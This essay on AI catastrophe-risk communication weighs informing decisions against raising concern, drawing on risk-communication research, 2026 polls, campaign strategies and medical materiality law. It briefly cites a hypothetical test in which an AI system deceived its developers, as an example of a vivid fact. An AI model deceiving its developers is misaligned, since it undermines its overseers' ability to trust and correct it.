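# Informing Decisions or Raising Concern: Choosing, Testing and Reporting the Goals of AI Risk Communication

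## The two aims and how each defines success

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Scientists, campaigners, companies and governments have tried, in reports, open letters, books and interviews, to explain it to people who do not work on AI. Some of these communicators want people to be able to make up their own minds, while others already have a view about what should happen and want people to worry more and back a policy.

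The same text can serve either aim, and two evaluators can correctly reach opposite verdicts on it if they test different aims. Suppose a thousand people read a four-page leaflet about what AI companies are trying to build, why some researchers fear that such systems could escape human control, why others doubt it, and what an international treaty to limit the most powerful systems would involve. Two evaluators then interview the readers. The first asks them to explain how a loss of control might happen, where experts disagree and what drawbacks a treaty might have. Most can do this much better than before, so she records a success. The second asks the same readers how worried they are and whether they now support the treaty. Their answers have hardly changed, so he records a failure.

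The first evaluator judges the leaflet as an attempt to *inform*, which means helping people make a choice that fits the evidence and their own values, whichever choice that is. The second judges it as an attempt to *raise concern*, which means getting people to worry more about a risk or support action against it.

When the aim is to inform decisions, readers must get the facts, understand them, and then choose in line with their values. One reader may end up supporting an AI treaty and another opposing it, and both can count as successes. When the aim is to raise concern, the message must make readers worry, the worry must raise the issue's salience (how high it ranks among the problems people think important), and policymakers must feel the pressure and act. Worry may not raise salience, since a person may worry a good deal about AI and still vote on the price of food. Understanding the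 facts may help a message raise concern and lead to action, but it is not strictly necessary.

### The origin of informing as an aim

The US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) is a clear early statement of the first aim. It covers how government agencies and large companies talk to the public about hazards such as radon, pesticides and toxic waste. The report counts risk communication as successful if people understand the relevant issues and actions better than before and are satisfied that they are adequately informed "within the limits of available knowledge". It rejects the test, used by some people, of whether the audience accepts the communicator's views. Better understanding, it adds, will not always bring agreement, because people differ in their interests and values.

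The National Research Council considered a decision maker adequately informed when none of the remaining information would justify a different choice. The council did not accept a change in behaviour as evidence of an informed choice. A person who is fully aware of the dangers may still decide to smoke, skydive or ride without a seat belt.

The satisfaction condition is the weaker of the two, since people can feel well informed and be wrong. The council included it because an audience that distrusts a source will reject even accurate information and learn nothing from it. Satisfaction is therefore worth asking about, but it is no substitute for comprehension, which is what people can correctly state, explain or infer when tested after a message.

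The council's own model case does not quite separate informing people from winning them over. In 1985 a waste company called ECOFLO obtained approval for a hazardous waste treatment plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, after a 15-minute final public hearing. Its vice president had spent months meeting neighbours, ministers, the fire department and a local environmental task force. He answered their questions in detail and changed his plans in response. Residents learned a lot, but the company also got the outcome it wanted. A case in which well-informed residents rejected the plant would have illustrated the definition better.

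The council also distinguished personal action from public debate, and AI catastrophe risk belongs mostly to the latter. A homeowner can test the basement for radon, but someone who reads a leaflet about AI has no equivalent step to take. Her choices are largely political, such as how to vote, whether to write to a representative and which organisation to support. For public debate, the council asked that people be confident that someone who shares their interests and values is well informed and represents them competently. It did not expect every citizen to master every issue. American political parties were not giving people that confidence on AI in October 2026. When ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked roughly 1,270 US adults which party they trusted more to handle AI, 49% answered "neither", the highest share for any of the thirteen issues in the poll.

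### From the numbers to the audience's decision

In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff described how risk communicators came to understand their task more fully. He divided twenty years of experience into stages, each with a strategy that practitioners hoped would be enough.

| "All we have to do is..." | What communicators do | Where it falls short |
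|---|---|---|
| get the numbers right | Work on controlling the risk and say little about it | If the risk becomes an issue, the earlier silence looks suspicious |
| tell them the numbers | Hand over estimates much as analysts produce them | Readers cannot make sense of them and conclude that the experts are out of touch |
| explain what we mean by the numbers | Add uncertainty and assumptions | Readers get a flood of detail, and some take candour about uncertainty for evasion |
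| show them that they've accepted similar risks in the past | Compare the risk with a familiar one | People weigh benefits too, so little follows from the comparison |
| show them that it's a good deal for them | Set out benefits beside risks | The same trade-off looks better or worse depending on its wording |
| treat them nice | Train speakers and show respect | A smooth delivery makes thin content look worse |
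| make them partners | Bring the public in early and use what it knows | Talks may reveal new problems, and real conflicts of interest remain |

The eighth and last entry is "all of the above", because each stage builds on the earlier ones without replacing them. Fischhoff called his account speculative because nobody had documented the history systematically.

Most of the communicators in that history were defending a technology and wanted the public to accept its risks. People who warn about AI catastrophe want nearly the opposite reaction, but they can get stuck at the same stages. An organisation that publishes a percentage chance of human extinction without explaining where it came from is at the second stage. Fischhoff thought that partnership could reduce alarm over minor risks and also generate concern "where it is warranted". The best outcome he could imagine was "fewer, but better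 conflicts", rather than a calm public.

Practice has changed less than research. Warren and Duckett (2026), in *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In*, revisited the stages thirty years later and judged that many practitioners still work mainly within the first three. They also found that practitioners, and the officials who commission them, widely see the job as correcting or persuading the public. Their commentary draws on their own experience and other scholars' work, so it gives no count of how many practitioners think this way. They would move partnership up to second, after getting the numbers right, but would still allow persuasion where there is a clear ethical reason for it.

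Fischhoff's third stage also brings in the audience's decision. Experts know far more about a hazard than a leaflet can hold, and they need more than expertise to decide what to leave out. They can use the audience's decision as a guide, because a fact matters more if knowing it could change what someone does. The mental-models approach, which Fischhoff described as his group's own, is a way of designing messages on that principle. Researchers draw an influence diagram, a map of the factors that create and control a hazard as science understands them. They then use open-ended and structured questions to find out the audience's "mental model", the set of beliefs people hold about how the hazard works. By comparing the two, they can see which gaps to fill, which correct beliefs to reinforce and which misconceptions to correct. Although this process starts with the experts' diagram, the diagram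 is mathematically related to a decision tree, which lays out a person's options and their possible outcomes. This relation helps researchers keep to material that bears on the choice, though Fischhoff conceded in a footnote that his group had not fully exploited it. For the AI leaflet, the principle means asking what a reader could do about the risk before deciding which facts about AI to print.

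### The origin of raising concern as an aim

The second aim is familiar from public-health and environmental campaigns, whose sponsors usually know in advance what they want people to do. The National Research Council discussed several American examples. Congress wrote the warnings on cigarette packs as part of an effort to persuade people to stop smoking. In 1988 the surgeon general sent a mass mailing on how to avoid AIDS, which the public largely welcomed. The Environmental Protection Agency told people about radon in their homes and also tried to convince them to test for it and, in some cases, to pay for expensive alterations.

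The closest precedent for the AI leaflet concerned the ozone layer. Some public officials saw evidence that chlorofluorocarbons, a class of industrial chemicals, endangered it. They passed the evidence on, but also tried to persuade the highest levels of government to support an international treaty that would cut production. The council reported that regulators in this position sometimes argue that they are obliged to persuade elected officials when a new risk calls for public action.

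Success in such work depends on what the sponsor wants to achieve. The council gave the example of an antidrug campaign built on appeals from sports stars, which succeeds if it keeps some teenagers from addiction, even if they learn nothing new about heroin or cocaine. The first evaluator would have nothing good to report about that campaign, but this would not matter to its sponsors.

The council did not treat influence as improper in itself, though it held that deception is never appropriate. It also recognised that one message often has both purposes. For instance, regulatory staff routinely write documents that defend a decision and summarise the evidence behind it.

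### Where AI communicators place themselves

People who communicate about AI catastrophe risk differ in where they stand between the two aims. The International AI Safety Report is near the informing end. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them, but it makes no policy recommendations. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it.

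In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it. The Center said it wanted to open up discussion and make it widely known how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Readers learn from the signatures who is worried, but the statement is about priority and names no policy to support or oppose, so salience is the natural measure of its success.

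The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had turned from technical research towards policy and communication, openly took up the second aim. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide, because it believed that nothing less would stop future AI from destroying humanity. More modestly, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the international controls they would need if they later decided to halt development.

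MIRI's reasoning follows the second chain almost step by step. Its main audience was policymakers, but it also had to reach the general public because elected policymakers want to please their constituents. It argued that regulation becomes more likely as more people call for it. It planned to use newspapers, podcasts, social media and books, and admitted that it could not easily measure which of them worked. It planned to leave protests and grass-roots campaigning to others.

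MIRI still promised to tell the truth as it knew it, and looked for writers who could restrict themselves to valid arguments. It also wanted policymakers to understand the danger, which resembles the first aim, but the two aims differ when someone understands the argument and disagrees. MIRI wrote that policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they came to understand that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems (systems whose goals conflict with human ones) will kill everyone. If a senator studies the argument, can restate it accurately and concludes that it is wrong, the communication has succeeded by the National Research Council's definition but failed by MIRI's objective.

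In 2024, MIRI was exploring projects that included a short book for general audiences. In September 2025, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they again argued for an international halt.

### How concerned the public already was in autumn 2026

How much a message can raise concern depends on how concerned people already are, and by autumn 2026 many Americans were concerned about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). A week later, an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

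Poll results on AI change with the wording of the question, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that all used random samples. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey, although many people chose a middle answer when one was offered. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center series in which the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The share was again 52% in June 2026, having stayed almost flat for three years even as young adults grew more worried.

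Roser read Quinnipiac's 73% as showing that most Americans believe AI could threaten the survival of humanity. That is a little strong, because people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. Other questions suggest that extinction was not the danger most people had foremost in mind:

- In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or increasing economic inequality (54%).
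- Quinnipiac University Poll respondents were more often worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%).
- Chapman University's yearly ranking of American fears, which Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) covered, had AI harming the political process in third place and AI hurting the economy in seventh. Corrupt government officials came first. Chapman collected its data in the spring, before the autumn's arguments about AI.

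How much room a communicator has to raise concern depends on the outcome measured. If the second evaluator counts everyone who is at least somewhat concerned, roughly three readers in four already qualify, and even a perfect leaflet could convert only the remaining quarter. A leaflet has more room to change how strongly people feel, or whether they regard extinction as a high risk. The room to increase policy support likewise depends on the policy. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. A leaflet arguing for a halt would therefore have far more people left to persuade than one arguing for standards.

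The averages also hide a growing political divide. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about that outcome rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. A second YouGov poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. YouGov surveys people who sign up to take part, a kind of panel Roser left out of his comparison, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

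American figures also don't reliably describe audiences elsewhere. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported a mix of concern and excitement across 37 countries, with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality.

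## Choosing an aim and being open about it

Anyone writing a leaflet on AI catastrophe risk has to choose an aim first, because the aim determines what to include. For example, a leaflet meant to inform needs a fair account of an AI treaty's downsides, but including one may make a leaflet less effective at building support for the treaty. There are serious arguments for both aims, and the right choice depends partly on who is communicating.

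### The case for informing

One argument for informing people is that it respects their autonomy, their right to make their own decisions. In medicine this right has legal force. Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, points out that doctors must tell patients what a treatment involves because they are about to do something to the patient's body. Public health agencies have no such duty when they tell people to eat more vegetables, and Brown thinks they have drifted into changing behaviour directly. She wants them to use risk communication to inform people's decisions, even if their wider goal is a healthier population.

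The medical argument applies only partly to AI, because a patient who refuses an operation mostly takes the risk herself, while a voter who opposes an AI treaty may be taking a risk on everyone's behalf. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, accept that persuasion is easier to justify when a choice can harm others, as with drunk driving or infectious disease. But an audience making a political choice deserves respect for a separate reason, which is that governments are supposed to learn what people want from votes and polls. If a campaign wins support for a treaty by hiding its drawbacks, that support does not show that people would want the treaty if they knew about them.

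People also weigh the same outcomes differently. For some women it is unclear whether the advantages of breast cancer screening outweigh the disadvantages, so a leaflet meant to raise attendance looks quite different from one meant to help a woman decide. The two leaflets would be much more alike for measles vaccination, because its benefits are so much larger than its harms. Extinction is like measles in that almost nobody wants it, but a treaty has drawbacks. It might delay new medical treatments, and a seriously ill reader could reasonably accept more risk than a healthy reader would to get them sooner.

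Oxman and colleagues hold that persuasion is harder to justify when the balance of advantages and disadvantages is less certain. In *Environmental Communication Strategies*, Tyson and Unson (2006) gave environmental advocates a similar rule. They recommend dialogue, such as participatory decision-making, when scientists and society both lack consensus. When scientists agree but society does not, communicators can educate or persuade, depending on how immediate the problem is. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, which suggests dialogue. However, immediacy affects the choice only when scientists agree, so the rule offers little help with a danger that may be both disputed and near.

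The communicator may also be wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration required the makers of two flu drugs, Relenza and Tamiflu, to state on the label that nobody had proved the drugs reduced complications. Meanwhile, as Oxman and colleagues recount, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was free to claim that the drugs reduced complications and saved lives. Authorities that play down uncertainty can also make it harder to run the studies that would reduce it, such as randomised trials of school closures. Informing readers gives them a better chance of catching a mistake, though a communicator who is wrong about AI may still pick the wrong facts to print.

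In a 2007 article on climate change, Fischhoff defended nonpersuasive communication even for the most urgent matters. Gade, in *At the AAAS Meetings, A Focus on Scientism and Climate Change Communication*, reports Fischhoff's worry that scientists who advocate come across as "peddlers rather than arbiters of truth" and put their credibility at risk. Losing credibility does more harm when a problem is urgent, because there is less time to win trust back. Experiments can test how much credibility scientists lose, and dana1981 (2017), in *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*, described one in which some kinds of advocacy did not reduce a climate scientist's credibility.

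Besley, Garlick and Benitez Gonalez (2026), in *Scientists’ Experiences With Getting Help Making Strategic Communication Choices*, reject Fischhoff's position outright. They argue that many risk scientists do want people to act, and that getting people to consider evidence is itself a behavioural goal. In their view, a scientist who wants people to weigh the evidence on vaccination will share much the same information as one who wants them to get vaccinated. This is their argument, not a finding from their interviews, which were about the help scientists get with communication. The argument is plausible for vaccination but fails for breast cancer screening, and an AI treaty is more like screening. A leaflet that helped people decide about the treaty would need a page on the treaty's drawbacks that a campaign leaflet could omit.

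### The case for raising concern

People who want to raise concern usually argue that if AI might kill everyone within a few years, it makes little sense to hand out balanced information and wait. Some scientists feel a similar duty to speak out about climate change. One of the 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* called it "totally unethical" to know of a coming harm and not say so. Oxman and colleagues give this view some support, since they allow proportionate precautions against a credible and urgent threat of serious harm even when the evidence is incomplete, and think greater risks make persuasion easier to justify.

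High stakes are a better reason to warn people than to steer their decisions. A scientist can fulfil a duty to speak by saying what she fears and why. Another of the climate scientists gave public talks as a duty but left the decision to individuals and voters. High stakes also do not show which policy is right, and a campaigner who feels certain about the danger can easily become just as certain about the remedy.

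A more strategic argument is that elected policymakers respond to public demand mainly on issues the public ranks high, while elites and institutions largely decide the rest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set this out in most detail in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. AI did not rank high in June 2025, when people in five countries placed it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The paper therefore argues that American policy would follow the technology lobby and a sympathetic administration unless campaigners mobilised at least some groups of voters. Campaigns on civil rights, climate and gun rights had done this before, and the paper cites research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable policy outcome since 1945.

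The first steps are well supported, since political scientists have studied the link between opinion and policy for decades. The list of successes is weaker evidence, because it leaves out campaigns that made an issue prominent and changed nothing. The final step has the least support. Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, which did worst in their message test, and they expect the resulting pressure to produce policies that also reduce catastrophic risk. But parents worried about chatbots may ask for age limits, and workers may ask for retraining. Politicians can provide both without regulating the most powerful systems. In the team's focus groups, people rarely connected the threat to their jobs with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

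Similar reframing has had disappointing results for climate change. *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a study in which presenting climate action as good for health or the economy did not change attitudes, even when participants saw no competing message. The researchers advised communicators to keep talking about the environmental risks.

Campaigners can also point to their opponents' money. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the cryptocurrency lobby's political success in the United States and new super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) set up to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. If one side persuades while the other only informs, the public may get a slanted picture. The National Research Council's 1989 report describes how interested parties disagreed over contamination by the chemical ethylene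 dibromide. In 1984 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that existing guidelines were dealing with it adequately, at about the same time as health officials in Massachusetts and Florida were taking contaminated grain products off the shelves. Food industry experts played down the risk, and scientists from environmental groups criticised the government for inaction.

The committee thought people could learn from such contests, as judges, elected officials and interested citizens often do by comparing messages from sources they know to be partisan. This is a good defence of open campaigning, but not of a campaign that poses as neutral, because then people do not know which messages to discount.

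The last argument is that nobody can present facts neutrally anyway. A leaflet has to leave things out, and its wording can change how people judge the facts it includes. In one experiment, people liked a vaccine less when told it was effective in half of all cases than when told it was fully effective against one of two equally common strains, although the protection was the same. Grist's *scientists and social power* goes further, arguing that scientists enter public debate because of their values and the ends they want, and never purely to share knowledge.

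Even if all of this is true, some selections can be more slanted than others. An author who chooses facts to help readers decide will sometimes include one that hurts her own side, while an author who chooses them to win support will do so only by mistake or as a tactic. Because nobody can write a complete guide to bias, the committee recommended outside scrutiny, such as the National Research Council's practice of choosing authors with different perspectives and sending their reports to independent reviewers.

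### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Brown defines persuasion as influence aimed at a particular outcome, and accepts that it can be manipulative. Philosophers often define persuasion instead as influence through reasons, and manipulation as influence that tricks people or bypasses their reasoning. Brown thinks this makes persuasion look too harmless. She borrows the example of a doctor who tells a patient a lot about the virtues of assistive technologies and little about their downsides. Everything the doctor says may be true, but the patient comes away with a distorted picture. Brown mainly criticizes "sneaky" persuasion, which looks like information but leaves out or reshapes evidence to get a result.

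One working test for manipulation is whether a message would still succeed if the audience knew what the author knew. Suppose a leaflet opens with a vivid account of humans losing control of an AI system, but labels it as imagined and names the campaign group that wrote it. Readers can judge it for themselves. Now suppose the leaflet quotes only alarmed scientists and does not mention that many of their colleagues disagree. It succeeds only as long as readers do not find out about the disagreement, so it is manipulative even if every quotation is accurate.

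The test can miss emotional pressure, since a picture of diseased lungs affects even smokers who know why it is there. For such material, the communicator should also ask whether the feeling is in proportion to the evidence. Oxman and colleagues similarly argue that people needed to know the COVID-19 pandemic was serious, but that exaggeration could cause needless fear and anger. They also consider it manipulative to withhold information about a serious, well-documented vaccine side effect, even if the vaccine's benefits far outweigh its harms.

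### Government bodies

Officials face tighter limits than campaigners because they hold a public trust and spend public money. The committee concluded that it could not write rules matching techniques to situations, but it described what makes official persuasion more acceptable. Acceptability depends partly on what officials want people to do or think. Promoting support for drug enforcement, for instance, is less controversial than promoting support for passing or repealing a particular law. It also depends on the technique, and the closer the technique comes to deception, the clearer the public purpose must be. That purpose should come from a legitimate public process, such as a decision by Congress, and not just from an official's own judgement.

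In 1976, the San Francisco office of the federal Energy Research and Development Administration distributed 78,000 pamphlets defending the safety of nuclear power during a California referendum campaign on the subject. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, published a critical report, and members of Congress were outraged. The energy agency damaged its credibility further by responding evasively.

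A government leaflet urging people to support an AI treaty would look a lot like that pamphlet, at least until a legislature had endorsed the treaty. It would also be hard to justify under the test that Oxman and colleagues set for health authorities. Before persuading, officials should be confident that the advantages outweigh the disadvantages and that most well-informed people would accept the justification. They should then publish that justification, including their criteria and judgements. Few governments could honestly claim such confidence about a treaty to limit the most powerful AI systems. They could claim it more easily for narrower advice, such as asking power companies to protect their control systems from AI-assisted attacks.

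These limits could leave a new danger unaddressed if officials wait for politicians and politicians wait for the public. The committee rejected a complete ban on official advocacy because officials are sometimes best placed to raise the alarm. A government institute that finds a dangerous capability in an AI system can publish the finding and tell ministers plainly how worried it is without running a campaign.

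### Scientists and Yoshua Bengio's two roles

In *The Honest Broker*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. described four idealised roles for scientists. The pure scientist and the science arbiter keep to scientific questions. The other two roles also deal with policy. The issue advocate argues for a particular policy, while the honest broker, as Gade summarises the idea, gives people the evidence and a broad range of possible actions and leaves the choice to them. A broker writing the AI leaflet would discuss safety standards, legal liability, a treaty and continuing as before. Judy Meyer and colleagues, however, argue that policy decisions improve when scientists provide their informed opinions and recommendations alongside a dispassionate assessment. The philosopher Michael Nelson believes scientists have a moral obligation, as citizens, to be "just and transparently honest advocates".

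In 1989, the climatologist Stephen Schneider described the tension between science and advocacy. He said that scientists like him had to tell the whole truth with all its caveats, but they also wanted to make the world better. For that they needed public support, which tempted them to offer frightening scenarios and say little about their doubts. He said each of them had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both. Critics have often left out that hope when quoting him.

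Much of Schneider's dilemma is about completeness. A scientist with thirty seconds on television cannot give every caveat, but she can avoid saying anything that the missing caveats would overturn.

Yoshua Bengio has acted as both a broker and an advocate. The International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, reviews the evidence without recommending policies. In 2023, before the report existed, he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In October 2025, while he was chair, he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

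Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, made the opposite choice. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, she declined to say what should be done about the findings because she saw that as a decision for society. Her approach protects a report from suspicion that its chair wrote it to suit a cause, but the public does not hear the policy views of someone who knows the evidence unusually well.

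Bengio's appeals do not make the report wrong, and because it has many authors, its chair's opinions influence it less than they would a personal essay. But readers who oppose a ban may distrust the report because of him, and those who trust it may think its other authors support his appeals. He can reduce both risks by saying in each appeal that he speaks for himself. It would also help if the report listed his public positions and included authors who reject them.

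### Campaign groups and the case for candour

A campaign group is free to persuade, but it still has to decide how openly to do so. Trippenbach and colleagues would have it lead with jobs and children. Nate Soares of MIRI gives nearly the opposite advice in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks people who fear that AI will kill everyone should say so plainly and often, especially if they work in policy. He argues that listeners pick up on social cues and treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He adds that they notice when someone's proposals don't match the danger she privately fears.

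Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After legislators weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it, one of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians saw it as ordinary regulation of a young industry, since people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He admitted that the episode fitted both explanations.

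His other evidence came from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time of writing none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so publicly. These reactions are better evidence about influential people willing to look at a book than about the wider public, on whom Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages. Both could be right about their own audiences, since a one-line warning of extinction may not persuade a busy stranger even if the full argument impresses a security expert.

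Candour rules out hiding the main reason for a proposal. Suppose a campaigner wants a law mainly because she fears extinction, but talks only about jobs because that message tests better. Everything she says may be true, but her audience would judge her proposals differently if they knew her reason. She can still begin with jobs if she cares about them and also says what worries her most. Candour does not require an extreme view, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against can say so.

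A campaigner can be honest about her own view, however, and still leave readers with no idea how strong the opposing case is. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers do not. That is a fair question to ask someone who calls the whole subject a fringe concern. But if it is used to argue that catastrophe is likely, it has a problem the committee identified in appeals to authority, which is that they can quote some scientists and leave out similar scientists who disagree. A campaign group should therefore tell readers that it is campaigning and where to find its best-informed critics.

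### AI companies

AI companies have a particular responsibility to inform the public because they know things about their own systems that nobody else does. They also have money at stake in what people believe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns about the risks of AI. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, reports that he has also said the company's safety-first positioning reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. A company's warning about AI in general can therefore also serve as an advertisement for that company. Proposals for regulation attract similar suspicion. Soares quotes J.D. Vance's objection that AI rules would entrench existing companies and make it harder for new ones to compete.

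Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. Gioino compares Amodei unfavourably with airlines, which by the 1930s kept mountains, night flights and maintenance out of their advertisements so that passengers wouldn't think of crashes. She argues that Amodei's talk of safety makes the whole industry look unsafe. Amodei denies that executives' warnings caused the public's negative view of AI, and blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised.

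Outsiders cannot tell from an AI company's warning alone whether it serves the company's interests, and a commercial interest would not make the warning false. The company can help by separating two kinds of message. When it reports what its own systems can do, it should aim to inform and let independent experts check both the evidence and the wording. When it argues for a law, it should say that it is trying to persuade and explain how the law would affect its sales, costs and competitors.

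### A procedure for choosing and disclosing an aim

The Committee on Risk Perception and Communication advised organisations to set explicit goals before writing, which includes deciding whether they may try to get people to act or only pass on neutral information. A communicator planning the AI leaflet could do this in six steps.

1. Write the aim in one sentence, and name a result that would count as failure. "Readers can explain the main arguments for and against a treaty" and "more readers support a treaty" are different aims and need different leaflets.
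2. Check that the role allows it. An official needs a mandate, and a scientist who chairs an evidence review needs to decide whether she is writing as chair or as herself.
3. If the aim is to persuade, write down why most well-informed people would accept the reasons for doing so. If that proves difficult, choose to inform, or campaign openly as one side of a dispute.
4. List the facts most likely to change a reader's mind in the unwanted direction. Keep them in an informing leaflet. In a campaign leaflet, do not hide or contradict them, and include any whose absence would mislead.
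5. State the aim and interests where readers will see them before the argument begins. A campaign group might write: "We want you to support an AI treaty. Our main reason is the risk of human extinction, which some experts consider very unlikely. Our funders are listed on the back."
6. Show the draft to someone who disagrees with it and ask what she thinks it is for. If she takes a campaign leaflet for a neutral guide, rewrite it before anyone else reads it.

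## Selecting the facts that could change a decision

The mental-models approach uses the audience's decision to determine what a leaflet should include. *Need to Know* (Fischhoff, 2000) goes further and ranks facts by their power to change a choice, regardless of how alarming or interesting they are.

A *material fact* is one that could change what a reasonable person would choose. If a gripping account of a test in which an AI system deceived its developers would not change readers' view of a safety law, the writer should use the space for a duller fact that could, such as whether inspectors could catch a company breaking the law.

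### Material facts in medical law

Doctors face a similar problem when they ask a patient to consent to treatment. About half of US states require them to disclose whatever is material to the patient's decision, as Fischhoff explains in a chapter of the FDA's *Communicating Risks and Benefits*. The other states require them to disclose what doctors in the same specialty usually disclose.

The UK Supreme Court chose the materiality standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, was anxious about giving birth vaginally. Her doctor knew of a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck, but did not mention it. The doctor testified that most women in this position would ask for a caesarean if told of the risk, which she thought was against their interests.

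The judges held that a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, or if the doctor ought to know that it would matter to this patient. The doctor said she had kept quiet because the fact would change patients' choices, which practically proved that the risk was material. The judges thought she should have set out both options and then argued for the one she preferred. Similarly, if a campaigner cuts a treaty's drawbacks from a leaflet because they might lead readers to oppose it, her reason is good evidence that the drawbacks are material.

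A fact can matter to people without changing what they do. *An Empirical Analysis of the Medical Informed Consent Doctrine* (Merz, 1991) describes a stricter test, which it calls "decisional causation". In most American states, patients who sue a doctor for not telling them something must show that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment if told. This test suits a leaflet on AI risk better than a test of whether a fact is significant, because almost any fact about human extinction will seem significant.

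Merz found that American courts did not require doctors to disclose every risk but had never set a clear limit on how much they had to disclose. A medical society in Louisiana counted 156 known risks for a single type of back operation. Some courts and commentators wanted doctors to disclose any risk of death or serious disability, however unlikely, while others also considered how often the harm occurred. In *Montgomery*, the judges refused to reduce materiality to a percentage, because whether a risk is material also depends on what the patient hopes to gain and what the alternatives are.

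### Simulated patients and the risks of carotid surgery

In 1993, Merz, Fischhoff and two colleagues tried to measure materiality for carotid endarterectomy, an operation in which surgeons scrape out an artery leading to the brain. The operation can prevent a stroke, but it can also cause one, along with many other complications.

The team used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each imaginary patient's characteristics at random from ranges they had specified. Each patient had a physical condition, which determined the chances of various outcomes, and a set of values, which determined how good or bad each outcome would be for that person. The team included only patients who would be better off with the surgery if it had no risks and cost nothing.

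For each patient, they multiplied the value of every outcome by its probability and added the results to get the expected utility of having the surgery. They then repeated the calculation with one risk included, using an estimate of its probability from medical research. If the total dropped below zero, the patient should decline the surgery, so that risk was material.

| Risk | Simulated patients who should decline on learning of it |
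|---|---|
| Death | 15.0% |
| Stroke or other neurological damage | 5.0% |
| Facial nerve paralysis | 3.0% |
| Heart attack | 1.1% |
| Lung damage | 0.9% |
| Headache | 0.8% |
| Repeat surgery | 0.4% |
| Tracheostomy (an opening cut in the windpipe) | 0.2% |
| Stomach or bowel upset | 0.09% |
| Broken teeth, liver damage, inflamed salivary glands, kidney problems | 0.01% each |

Each percentage is the share of patients who should refuse the operation once they know how likely that event is, not the chance of the event itself. In the first row, 15% should refuse once they know how likely the operation is to kill them. Fischhoff concluded that knowing the top three risks would be enough for most patients. A writer might not guess that facial paralysis ranks above a heart attack, or headaches above a second operation. A risk's effect on choices depends on how likely it is as well as how bad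 it is.

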